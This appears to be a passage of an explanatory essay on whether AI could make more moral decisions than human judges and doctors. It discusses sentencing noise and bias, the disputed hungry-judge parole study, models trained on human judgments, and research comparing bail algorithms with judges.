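# Could AI make more moral decisions than humans in justice and healthcare, and what would it have to learn from people?

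## What "more moral than humans" could mean, and how well humans do

Judges decide who goes to prison and for how long. Doctors and hospital committees decide who gets treated first and who gets a donated organ. These are moral decisions because they put some people's interests ahead of others', and the people who make them often have little time and disagree. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, date the first statistical models in criminal justice to the 1920s, and Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, notes that artificial intelligence (AI) already matches kidney donors with patients. Today's tools range from formulas that score a defendant's risk to language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in words. Whether any of them could make more moral decisions than people, and not just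 faster or more accurate ones, depends on what "more moral" means and how well people decide now.

### Prediction and value in two decisions

Suppose a judge must decide how long to imprison an offender between 18 and 24 years old who has pleaded guilty to bank robbery. He has no criminal record and followed the lead of others. The robbers took less than $1,000, but they used a weapon and seriously injured at least one person. Part of the decision is predicting how likely he is to offend again and whether a long sentence would deter him or anyone else. The rest is a value judgment, which is about how much outcomes matter rather than how likely they are. The judge has to weigh public safety against years of a young man's life, and decide what he deserves for the injury regardless of what he does later.

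Judges are not very good at predicting who will re-offend. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to re-offend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those forecasts and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A machine could predict better than that and still be no help in deciding what the young man deserves.

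An organ decision also involves both predictions and a value judgment. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Suppose one set of swaps would give kidneys to five patients, and another would give them to four who are younger and have small children. Estimating how long each kidney would last and how long each patient would live without it requires prediction, but deciding whether to maximize the number of transplants requires a value judgment. Conitzer lists age, other aspects of health, dependents and even a criminal record as factors one might also consider.

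He adds that the number of possible combinations of swaps grows so fast that no committee could review them all, so software has to narrow them down first. Unless someone builds a view of what matters into the software before it searches, nobody can be sure that its shortlist includes a good option.

### Three senses of "more moral"

The most modest claim is that a machine makes fewer errors than humans by a standard that everyone accepts. Hardly anyone defends giving two identical defendants different sentences because they had different judges, or moving a patient up a waiting list in return for a bribe. To test this claim, researchers need human and machine decisions on the same cases, and either a record of what happened afterwards or a set of equivalent cases to check who treats like cases alike. The test still requires some value judgment, because people who agree that a missed heart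 attack is an error may disagree about how many false alarms to accept to avoid one.

A stronger claim is that the machine agrees more closely with people's considered judgments, meaning those they would make if they were informed, attentive and free of known biases. Conitzer points out that people make poor moral decisions when they are tired, ill or drunk, or have a personal stake in the outcome. A machine could in principle learn from the judgments they make at better moments. Testing the claim would require judgments people made under good conditions, on cases the machine had not seen, and the machine would have to match those judgments more closely than busy practitioners do. Considered judgments also differ from person to person, so somebody must choose whose to collect and how to combine them.

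The most ambitious claim is that a machine could be right where most people are wrong. There is some reason to take this seriously, since large majorities have at times accepted slavery, and a system that learned from their judgments would have learned to accept it too. But this claim is the hardest to test, because testing it requires a standard independent of present opinion. Logic, probability and game theory have such standards, so a surprising proof can be checked line by line. Conitzer argues that moral reasoning has no framework that is both precise and broadly endorsed. When a machine disagrees with nearly everyone, an observer cannot tell from its answer alone whether it is right.

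One could ask the machine for its reasons and see whether people come to accept them. If they did, that would only be evidence for the previous claim, that its answer fits their considered judgments, and a persuasive argument can still be a bad one. It also wouldn't show whether the machine had moral competence, meaning that it gave its answer because of the morally relevant considerations.

### What "reliably" requires

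A machine makes reliably better decisions than humans only if it does better across the range of cases it will handle, including unusual defendants and patients. Its answers must also stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Its worst decisions matter as well as its average ones, because a good average doesn't help the person subjected to a terrible decision.

A model can show little bias on average and still be unreliable, because its answers to the same case can vary widely. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five language models from 2025 short legal cases and changed one irrelevant detail at a time, generally running each version ten times. In one case, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. In earlier research on people, a similar difference in prestige moved the likelihood of a death sentence by about 1.5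 points on a ten-point scale. The four models that answered moved by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on average, but individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9. In an employment discrimination case where only the company's prestige varied, one model's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The study is small, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

The worst case also depends on how people use the system. Conitzer observes that where AI acts too fast for human review, nothing inherently limits how bad the consequences can be. A faulty tool adopted by a whole state also affects more defendants than one harsh judge does, because it repeats its fault in every courtroom.

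### Bias, noise, labels and proxies

Bias is error in the same direction across many decisions or decision makers, so averaging does not remove it. Noise is unwanted variation in decisions about the same or equivalent cases. Suppose the right sentence for an offense is four years. Three judges who give two, four and six years are noisy, but their average is right. Three who all give six years are biased but not noisy. Three who give four, six and eight years are both biased and noisy.

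A standard measure of total error squares each judge's distance from the right answer and takes the average. It splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the judges' own mean, so it measures the noise. For the judges who give four, six and eight years, the bias is 2, which squares to 4, and the variance is about 2.7, so the total error is about 6.7. Removing either part reduces the error. According to Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors argue that attention to bias has overshadowed noise. Noise does not cancel out for defendants, because two extra years for one person are still unfair when another person serves two too few.

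The other two terms, label and proxy, concern how a machine learns. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the usual method as predicting a result from some facts about a case. The system learns from past cases in which both the facts and the result are on record, and the recorded result is the case's label. For a bail tool, the label might be whether the defendant was arrested again. Re-arrest is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really care about, which here is crime. People choose the label, and a machine can become very good at predicting one that is a poor proxy.

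### How much judges differ

The first national survey of sentencing disparity among US federal judges took place in 1979 (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981, *Sentence Decisionmaking*). Interviewers visited 264 judges and asked them to sentence the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, and the judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and fine.

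For the 208 judges in the main analysis, the facts of the case explained 45 percent of the variance in prison time. Each judge's general tendency to give long or short terms explained another 21 percent. A further 23 percent came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Together, these differences between judges explained 44 percent of the variance, almost as much as the facts of the case.

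Interviewers asked 101 judges what they mainly hoped to achieve by sentencing the young bank robber described earlier, the first of the 16 cases. Of these judges, 39 percent wanted to deter others, 25 percent to rehabilitate him and 18 percent to deter him from reoffending. The rest wanted retribution or to keep him off the streets. Judges who wanted him off the streets gave the longest prison terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate him gave the shortest. They named these goals after choosing the sentence, so the goals may partly be rationalizations. Still, a majority agreed on the main goal in only three of the 16 cases. Much of what looks like noise to a defendant is therefore disagreement about values, which better forecasts would not remove.

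Seven facts on a card give far less information than a trial, and Clancy and colleagues treat their figures as indicators, not precise measures, of disparity in real courts. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) uses a more realistic test, a Polish judicial exam in which 232 candidates spent up to six and a half hours on the same court file of more than 100 pages, with their careers at stake. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54 percent gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent actual prison and 5 percent a fine. The prison terms ran from a few months to several years. The candidates were at the start of their careers, and sitting judges might converge with experience. But Uhl points out that judges seldom learn how their colleagues would have decided, so even the harshest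 judge in a district may not know they are the harshest.

Records of real sentences also suggest that punishment depends partly on the judge, though this evidence is less certain. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, studied 873 federal judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares judges only with others in the same courthouse, where cases are generally assigned at random and should therefore be similar overall. In half of the 159 courthouses, the median prison sentences of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by at least 16 months. In Philadelphia, which had 23 judges, the medians ranged from zero to 64 months. Seven courthouses had no gap. TRAC warns that assignment is not always random and that a difference does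 not prove unwarranted disparity. Comparing the two extremes also exaggerates the typical gap between judges, especially in a large courthouse.

Sentences also depend on which prosecutor handles the case. The criminologist Cassia Spohn and her co-authors found that in three federal districts, sentences varied by as much as 6.5 months between judges but by a year between prosecutors, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Cassia Spohn*. Replacing only the judge with a machine would leave the differences between prosecutors in place.

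### The parole boards and the meal break

A judge's decisions may also vary from hour to hour, though the best-known evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break. They cautiously suggested mental fatigue as the cause. The result is now commonly used to argue for bringing AI into the courts, and Liu's paper opens with it.

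The inference works only if the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people who took part in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they win parole less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after controlling for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was as large.

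Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly but will not start one that looks too long to finish before the break. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the unfavorable cases still fit but only 12 percent of the favorable ones, so refusals cluster at the end of a session and approvals at the beginning of the next. This explanation works only if the judge has some hint of how long the next case will take. Without that, the decline appeared only when Glöckner also copied the original study's practice of dropping the last 5 percent of cases in each session and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly.

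The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner calculates that it is more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect, while an experiment on mental fatigue across 23 laboratories found almost no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that if hunger affected people this strongly, everyone would notice the chaos before lunch. Economists who later examined early-release decisions found a similar but weaker pattern, so a small effect of fatigue or hunger may well exist. The case for human inconsistency does not depend on that effect being large. Ludwig and Mullainathan, for instance, cite a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

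### Actual judges or an ideal of justice

If human judges are this inconsistent, a machine might not have to be very good to do better. But people disagree about whether human judges are the right comparison. Chiao, who contributed to Ryberg and Roberts's edited book on AI and sentencing, argues that computers should be measured against existing practice rather than an ideal no court has ever met. This argument is strong because defendants face actual judges, and rejecting a better tool for being imperfect leaves them worse off.

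Another chapter of the book, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, grants that a small improvement on the status quo can be worth having, but objects that nobody can call a change an improvement without saying what ideal it moves toward. The chapter judges humans and machines by how far each is able to make a legitimate sentencing decision.

A machine could give every offender the average of the sentences a group of judges would have given, which would remove all the noise between judges. But if the judges are two years too harsh on average, every offender would get two years too many, including those who would have drawn a lenient judge. Total error would still fall, from about 6.7 to 4 in the earlier example, and the machine would look like a clear success if it were compared with actual judges only on consistency.

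Chiao is right to compare the machine with the judges a court has, since the practical choice is between them. The reply is right that the comparison needs a standard for what counts as better. Few people dispute the standard of treating equal cases equally, and human judges could do much better by it. People don't agree on a standard for the length of the young bank robber's sentence, so a machine cannot outdo the judges there until someone has decided what the sentence is for.

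## How a model trained on human judgments can outdo the people it learned from

Psychologists showed more than fifty years ago that a model trained on human decisions can make better decisions than the people it learned from. Even a simple formula fitted to one expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert, because it weighs the facts as the expert usually does, but without the lapses. It also reproduces any mistake that the expert makes every time.

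### Goldberg's psychologists and their formulas

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients from seven US hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as anxiety. The psychologists saw only 11 scores from each patient's personality questionnaire and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

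For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a fixed weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, so the ratings were the labels. He used the patients' diagnoses only afterwards, to check the accuracy of both the psychologist and the formula.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built formulas from only a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas still did better 72 percent of the time.

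His explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored, tired or distracted may rate identical scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives them the same rating. Another of his results fits this explanation. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove.

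Later reviews found the same effect in many other tasks, though they disagree about its size. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 sets of judgments from 78 papers. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and formulas fitted to those judgments correlated 0.64. The comparison somewhat overstates the formulas' accuracy, because it does not test them on new cases.

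In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that formulas did better than people in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and there was no gain in medical tasks. When they corrected for measurement error, using a smaller set of studies, the average gain rose to 0.23, the gain in medical tasks was large, and the gain over experts was larger than the gain over novices. The evidence that such formulas usually help is therefore much better than the evidence about how much they help or whom they help.

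Consistency can matter more than choosing good weights. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) studied 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The researchers replaced the overall rating with a formula that weighted the seven ratings at random, using the same weights for every candidate. They repeated this 10,000 times in each of three samples. The random formulas predicted later job performance better than the psychologists did in 77 percent of the runs in one sample and in every run in the other two.

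The psychologists still supplied the seven ratings, and the researchers allowed only positive weights, so somebody had to know that leadership counts in a candidate's favor. In a moral decision, people may disagree about that kind of question, such as whether having small children should count in a kidney patient's favor.

### Which errors averaging removes

The average squared error is bias² plus noise², and a model of people's judgments can remove only the noise. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judges' decisions, roughly the typical distance between one judge's decision and the average decision. Each judge's error is the bias plus that judge's deviation from the average. Squaring this sum gives bias², the squared deviation, and twice the bias times the deviation. Averaged across all the judges, the squared deviation is the variance, or noise², and the last term is zero because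 the deviations average zero.

Suppose judges' sentences are on average 6 months too harsh (the bias), with a standard deviation of 12 months (the noise). Averaging the sentences of several independent judges divides the square of the noise by the number of judges but doesn't change the bias. A model that learned the average sentence exactly would have no noise.

| Who decides | Bias² | Noise² | Average squared error |
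|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| The average of nine judges | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| A model of the average judgment | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The model removes 80 percent of the squared error, but training it on more sentences from the same judges would not reduce the remaining 36. Researchers might not notice this error, because the model would get a perfect score if they tested it against the judges' average sentence, which is also 6 months too harsh. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that when judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too.

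It also matters whose decisions the model learns from. A model trained on the decisions of one unusually harsh judge will be harsh too, while one trained on the decisions of a whole court balances that harshness against other judges' leniency.

Splitting error in this way treats every difference from the average as noise, which is doubtful when judges have different goals, as they did in the 1979 survey. If some judges sentence to rehabilitate and others to deter, the average sentence may suit neither purpose. Calling it more accurate assumes that a right answer exists and lies near the middle.

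### When a majority makes things worse

For a choice between two options, such as jail or release, a majority vote takes the place of averaging. Suppose eleven judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which happens about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

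If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The same calculation gives the majority about a 25 percent chance of being right with eleven judges and a 2 percent chance with 101.

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the optimistic half of this result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong and the voters' errors to be independent. Judges who vote in secret and never speak to one another can still make the same errors, because they may hear the same misleading witness, share the same training or sit in the same hot room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence assumption as "notoriously violated".

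Suppose that in a fifth of all cases a witness seems honest but is lying. Each judge is right in 70 percent of ordinary cases but only 20 percent of these misleading ones, or 60 percent overall. A majority of eleven judges would be right in 92 percent of the ordinary cases and about 1 percent of the misleading ones. With more judges, the majority's accuracy would level off at 80 percent overall. This fits a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, who show under more realistic assumptions that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. But a defendant facing a lying witness would have a one in five chance of a correct verdict from a single judge, and only about one in a hundred from the majority of eleven.

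### Chess players and simulated experts

Generative AI models, which include language models, learn by predicting what people wrote or did next. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* when such a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They trained small models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next move and never received the rules or the players' ratings.

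A model of this kind gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it makes each move as often as the probabilities indicate, including blunders. Near 0, it almost always makes the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting, a model at temperature 1 can never beat the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of all those players' scores. Imitation therefore removes noise only if the model also favors the most common answer.

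With the temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in its training games were not varied enough to cancel out, and they found less variety in the players' moves in common positions. They stress that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

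A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two more ways a model can surpass its sources. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

The first simulations used experts who made independent errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right one could win with a fifth of the votes. The eleven judges who were each right 40 percent of the time did worse as a group because they had only two options, so all their errors fell on the same wrong answer.

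Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may not correct their errors. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Hospital records may partly meet the second condition, since heart specialists make many heart disease diagnoses. Sentencing records probably don't, because courts generally assign cases at random, so the judges who understand a type of case best don't decide more of them.

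The other way is to combine facts that no single expert had put together. This was harder for the model, which answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Of the three routes, only this one leads to answers none of the teachers could have given. But the questions all had factual answers that followed from other facts, so the experiment does not show that value judgments can be combined in the same way.

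### Insight or noise?

A defender of human judgment could object that an unusual decision is sometimes the best one, because an experienced judge or doctor may notice something that matters in that case and hardly any other. Psychologists call this a broken-leg cue, because a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema will fail in the week he breaks his leg. A model that smooths out unusual decisions would remove these insights as well as the noise.

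Goldberg's figures make it possible to estimate how much insight his formulas lost. A standard equation splits a psychologist's accuracy into two parts:

psychologist's accuracy = formula's accuracy × consistency + insight

Consistency measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the formula, and insight is whatever they get right beyond it. The typical psychologist's accuracy of 0.28 is roughly the formula's accuracy times the psychologist's consistency, plus insight (0.31 × 0.77 + 0.045). Switching to the formula therefore gained about 0.07 by making the ratings consistent and lost about 0.045 in insight. The averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists were already consistent, so switching lost slightly more than it gained. The objection is partly right, because these psychologists did have some insight that the formulas missed.

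Some of what the simple formula missed may have been a more complicated rule. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later analysis of the same data, found that models matched the psychologists' ratings better when they also considered how widely a patient's scores were spread. This does not prove that the rule was correct. But a flexible modern model could learn such a rule, so it need not lose as much insight as the 1970 formula did.

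A fact that matters in only one case, known as a broken-leg cue, is harder for a model to learn. Yu and Kuncel accept that such cues exist but argue that they are rare, while opportunities for error are common. People also see them where there are none, much as bail judges can react to details that predict nothing. The psychologists in their study may have had résumés and personal impressions that the formulas lacked, yet they predicted less accurately than the formulas did. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise conclude that the benefit of removing inconsistency usually outweighs the loss of personal knowledge. They also found that formulas had less of an advantage over experienced people, and in tasks where people had to identify the relevant facts themselves. This suggests that human skill lies more in noticing relevant facts than in weighing them.

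Giving people the same case again later can help tell insight from noise. A lapse of attention probably won't recur, and people asked twice which of two patients should get a kidney sometimes change their answers. But a prejudice can recur as reliably as an insight, so it also helps to ask for the reason behind an unusual decision and see whether the outcome supports that reason or colleagues change their minds when they hear it.

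Value judgments may have no outcome to check them against, and colleagues may be slow to change their minds. An early opponent of slavery would have answered consistently, but a model trained to give the majority's answer would still have discarded that view along with the random errors.

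## Bail decisions: algorithms compared with judges

Bail is one of the decisions where a machine has the best chance of outperforming judges, because the law makes it mostly a prediction that can be checked against later events. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York City this happens within 24 hours, according to ideas42 (2021), a nonprofit that applies behavioral science to public policy. The judge can release defendants on their promise to return, release them under conditions that don't involve money, set bail that they must post to go free, or keep them in jail.

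The legal question at a bail hearing is what the defendant would do if released, not whether they are guilty or how to punish them. In most US jurisdictions, judges are supposed to consider both the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and the risk that they would commit a new crime. In New York, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of a missed court date, although *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes this rule as applying only to non-felony cases.

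A wrong prediction does harm whether the defendant is jailed or released. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man in Kentucky whom police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make people lose their jobs, and jailed defendants are more likely to plead guilty. A defendant who is wrongly released may miss the trial or harm someone.

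An algorithm can rank defendants by risk, but somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies jail, and that is a value judgment. Suppose ten defendants each have a 40 percent chance of missing court. On average, jailing all ten would prevent four missed court dates and lock up six people who would have come back.

### The New York City study

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It uses data on the release decisions New York City judges made for 758,027 defendants between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, built their algorithm on 80 percent of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent.

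The algorithm consists of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a series of questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and each new tree is fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier ones predicted worst. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. It was trained to predict whether a released defendant would later miss a court date, whereas Goldberg's formulas were trained to predict psychologists' judgments.

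For the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, the algorithm predicted a 62.6 percent chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5 percent of this group. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court, compared with 15 percent of all released defendants. Police arrested 62.7 percent of them for new offenses, and 4.8 percent for murder, rape or robbery. These outcomes are evidence against the possibility that judges had noticed something reassuring about these people that was not in the data.

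These figures don't prove that the judges made mistakes. A judge who thinks jail is a terrible thing to do to an unconvicted person might knowingly release someone with a 60 percent risk. But that judge should not also jail people whose risk is much lower. To find out whether judges did that, and what the consequences were, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the data.

### What would the jailed defendants have done?

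Bail data contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. This can make an algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who see gang tattoos that the data do not record. If judges jail every young defendant with such a tattoo, the data will contain outcomes only for young people without one. An algorithm could then rate all young defendants as low risk and recommend releasing them, including those with gang tattoos.

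Because some judges are stricter than others, researchers can compare an algorithm with judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. Researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved. They can let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of these to jail, then compare the number of missed court dates among the other 80 with the number among the 80 people the strict judge released. Both methods jail 20 people in total.

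The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants. In New York, which judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was working that day, and the researchers compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. They sorted the judges into five groups by strictness. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and its rate of missed court dates was 9.9 percent lower. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of additional defendants to jail, the rate would have been 20.1 percent lower. It could have matched the judges' reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants instead of 6.6.

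The judges did worse because they jailed people from across the risk range. The algorithm would have selected every extra detainee from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third of the judges' extra detainees came from that group. So the judges were bad at ranking defendants by risk, not just more tolerant of risk than the algorithm.

One weakness of this method is that the algorithm starts from the lenient judges' choices. If those judges were unusually good at spotting risky people, the algorithm would get credit for their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people the lenient judges had released. The model predicted the behavior of people released by stricter judges about equally well, which suggests the lenient judges had no special skill.

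### How much crime and jailing the algorithm could prevent

The researchers also simulated a larger change in which the algorithm ranked all defendants and judges followed its ranking. If judges had jailed as many people as before, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7 percent. The city could instead have jailed about 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The study's headline claim of a quarter less crime refers to missed court dates, which the researchers call "crime" in their New York results. Arrests for new offenses would have fallen by 11 percent.

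In this simulation, the algorithm releases some people whom judges had jailed, so no one knows whether they would have missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released, then tested harsher assumptions. Even if many of the newly released people were three times as likely to miss court as the algorithm predicted, missed court dates would still have fallen by about 18 percent. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes are known.

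The result also holds outside New York. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, a similar algorithm would have reduced missed court dates and new arrests, taken together, by 18.8 percent without jailing more people. But both results come from simulations that assume judges would always follow the algorithm's recommendations.

The outcome the researchers chose for the algorithm to predict had a large effect on which harms it prevented. When they trained it to predict arrests for murder, rape and robbery, those arrests fell by 57 percent in the simulation, but missed court dates fell by only 3 percent. Someone therefore has to decide which harm matters most before training starts. Arrests are also a flawed measure of crime.

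People also have to decide what racial equality should mean in bail decisions. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0 percent of defendants and 88.9 percent of those whom judges jailed. In the simulation, they would have made up 90.1 percent of those jailed by the algorithm, even though it did not use race. The researchers then required the algorithm to release the same share of each racial group. Missed court dates still fell by 23.0 percent, slightly less than the 24.7 percent without the requirement. However, meeting the requirement means ranking each group separately, so two people with the same predicted risk can receive different decisions because of their race.

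Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a much larger scale. They trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, without data on whether anyone came back to court. Jailing people in the order that this model predicted worked better than the judges' real decisions. The model of judges reduced missed court dates by 13.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for the second-most-lenient judges. Models of seven individual judges also did better than real judges.

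Across the four stricter groups, the model of judges achieved between a third and a half of the risk algorithm's extra reduction just by removing inconsistency. Much of the rest probably comes from correcting mistakes that judges share, such as giving too little weight to a defendant's criminal record. To avoid those mistakes, a machine also has to learn from defendants' behavior.

The New York results support the most modest of the three senses of "more moral", which is making fewer errors by a standard that everyone accepts. Nearly everyone would prefer fewer missed court dates if no more people went to jail. The results are much less useful for deciding how many people should be in jail. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who argues that this question is philosophical and political. She is right, but a judge who jails a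 low-risk person and releases a high-risk one has made a mistake, whatever level of risk justifies jail.

### When judges can override the algorithm

In practice, judges usually receive a score and are free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how judges use this discretion, with data on 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of previous convictions. It recommended jail for the riskiest 16 percent of defendants and release for everyone else.

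Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to jail. An override could simply mean that a judge was more lenient or stricter than the algorithm's designers. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 percent it rated safest. They counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct.

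The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so their outcomes were missing here too. The researchers again relied on cases having reached judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and others released fewer. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if everyone had been released.

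One study found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. These estimates have wide margins of error, especially the 69 percent figure, and the researchers could not reliably grade individual judges.

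They estimate that 15.9 percent of the defendants whom judges released misbehaved, and that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. This shows how poorly the judges chose whom to release, but releasing everyone would still have increased the total number who misbehaved. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those misbehaved. If they had released all 100, about 15 would have.

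The judges might have had aims that this measure leaves out, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each kind of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only new violent crime. These results make it hard to explain the judges' performance as a reasonable difference in values.

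The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, political party, race, gender and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Police work was the only background that made a clear difference, with former police officers less likely to outperform the algorithm.

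The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants. The better judges more often ordered treatment or counseling instead of money bail.

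As with Goldberg's psychologists, the difference is between insight and noise, but here outcomes show which judges had insight and which added noise. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so much of the information the better judges used was already on paper, and a future algorithm could use some of it too. On average, the better judges also treated white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk more equally. A court that removed all human discretion would lose these judges' advantage in both accuracy and equal treatment.

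### Recommendations and blame

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, and a recommendation adds a view about how much risk is acceptable. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates the effects of the two by studying a change in Kentucky.

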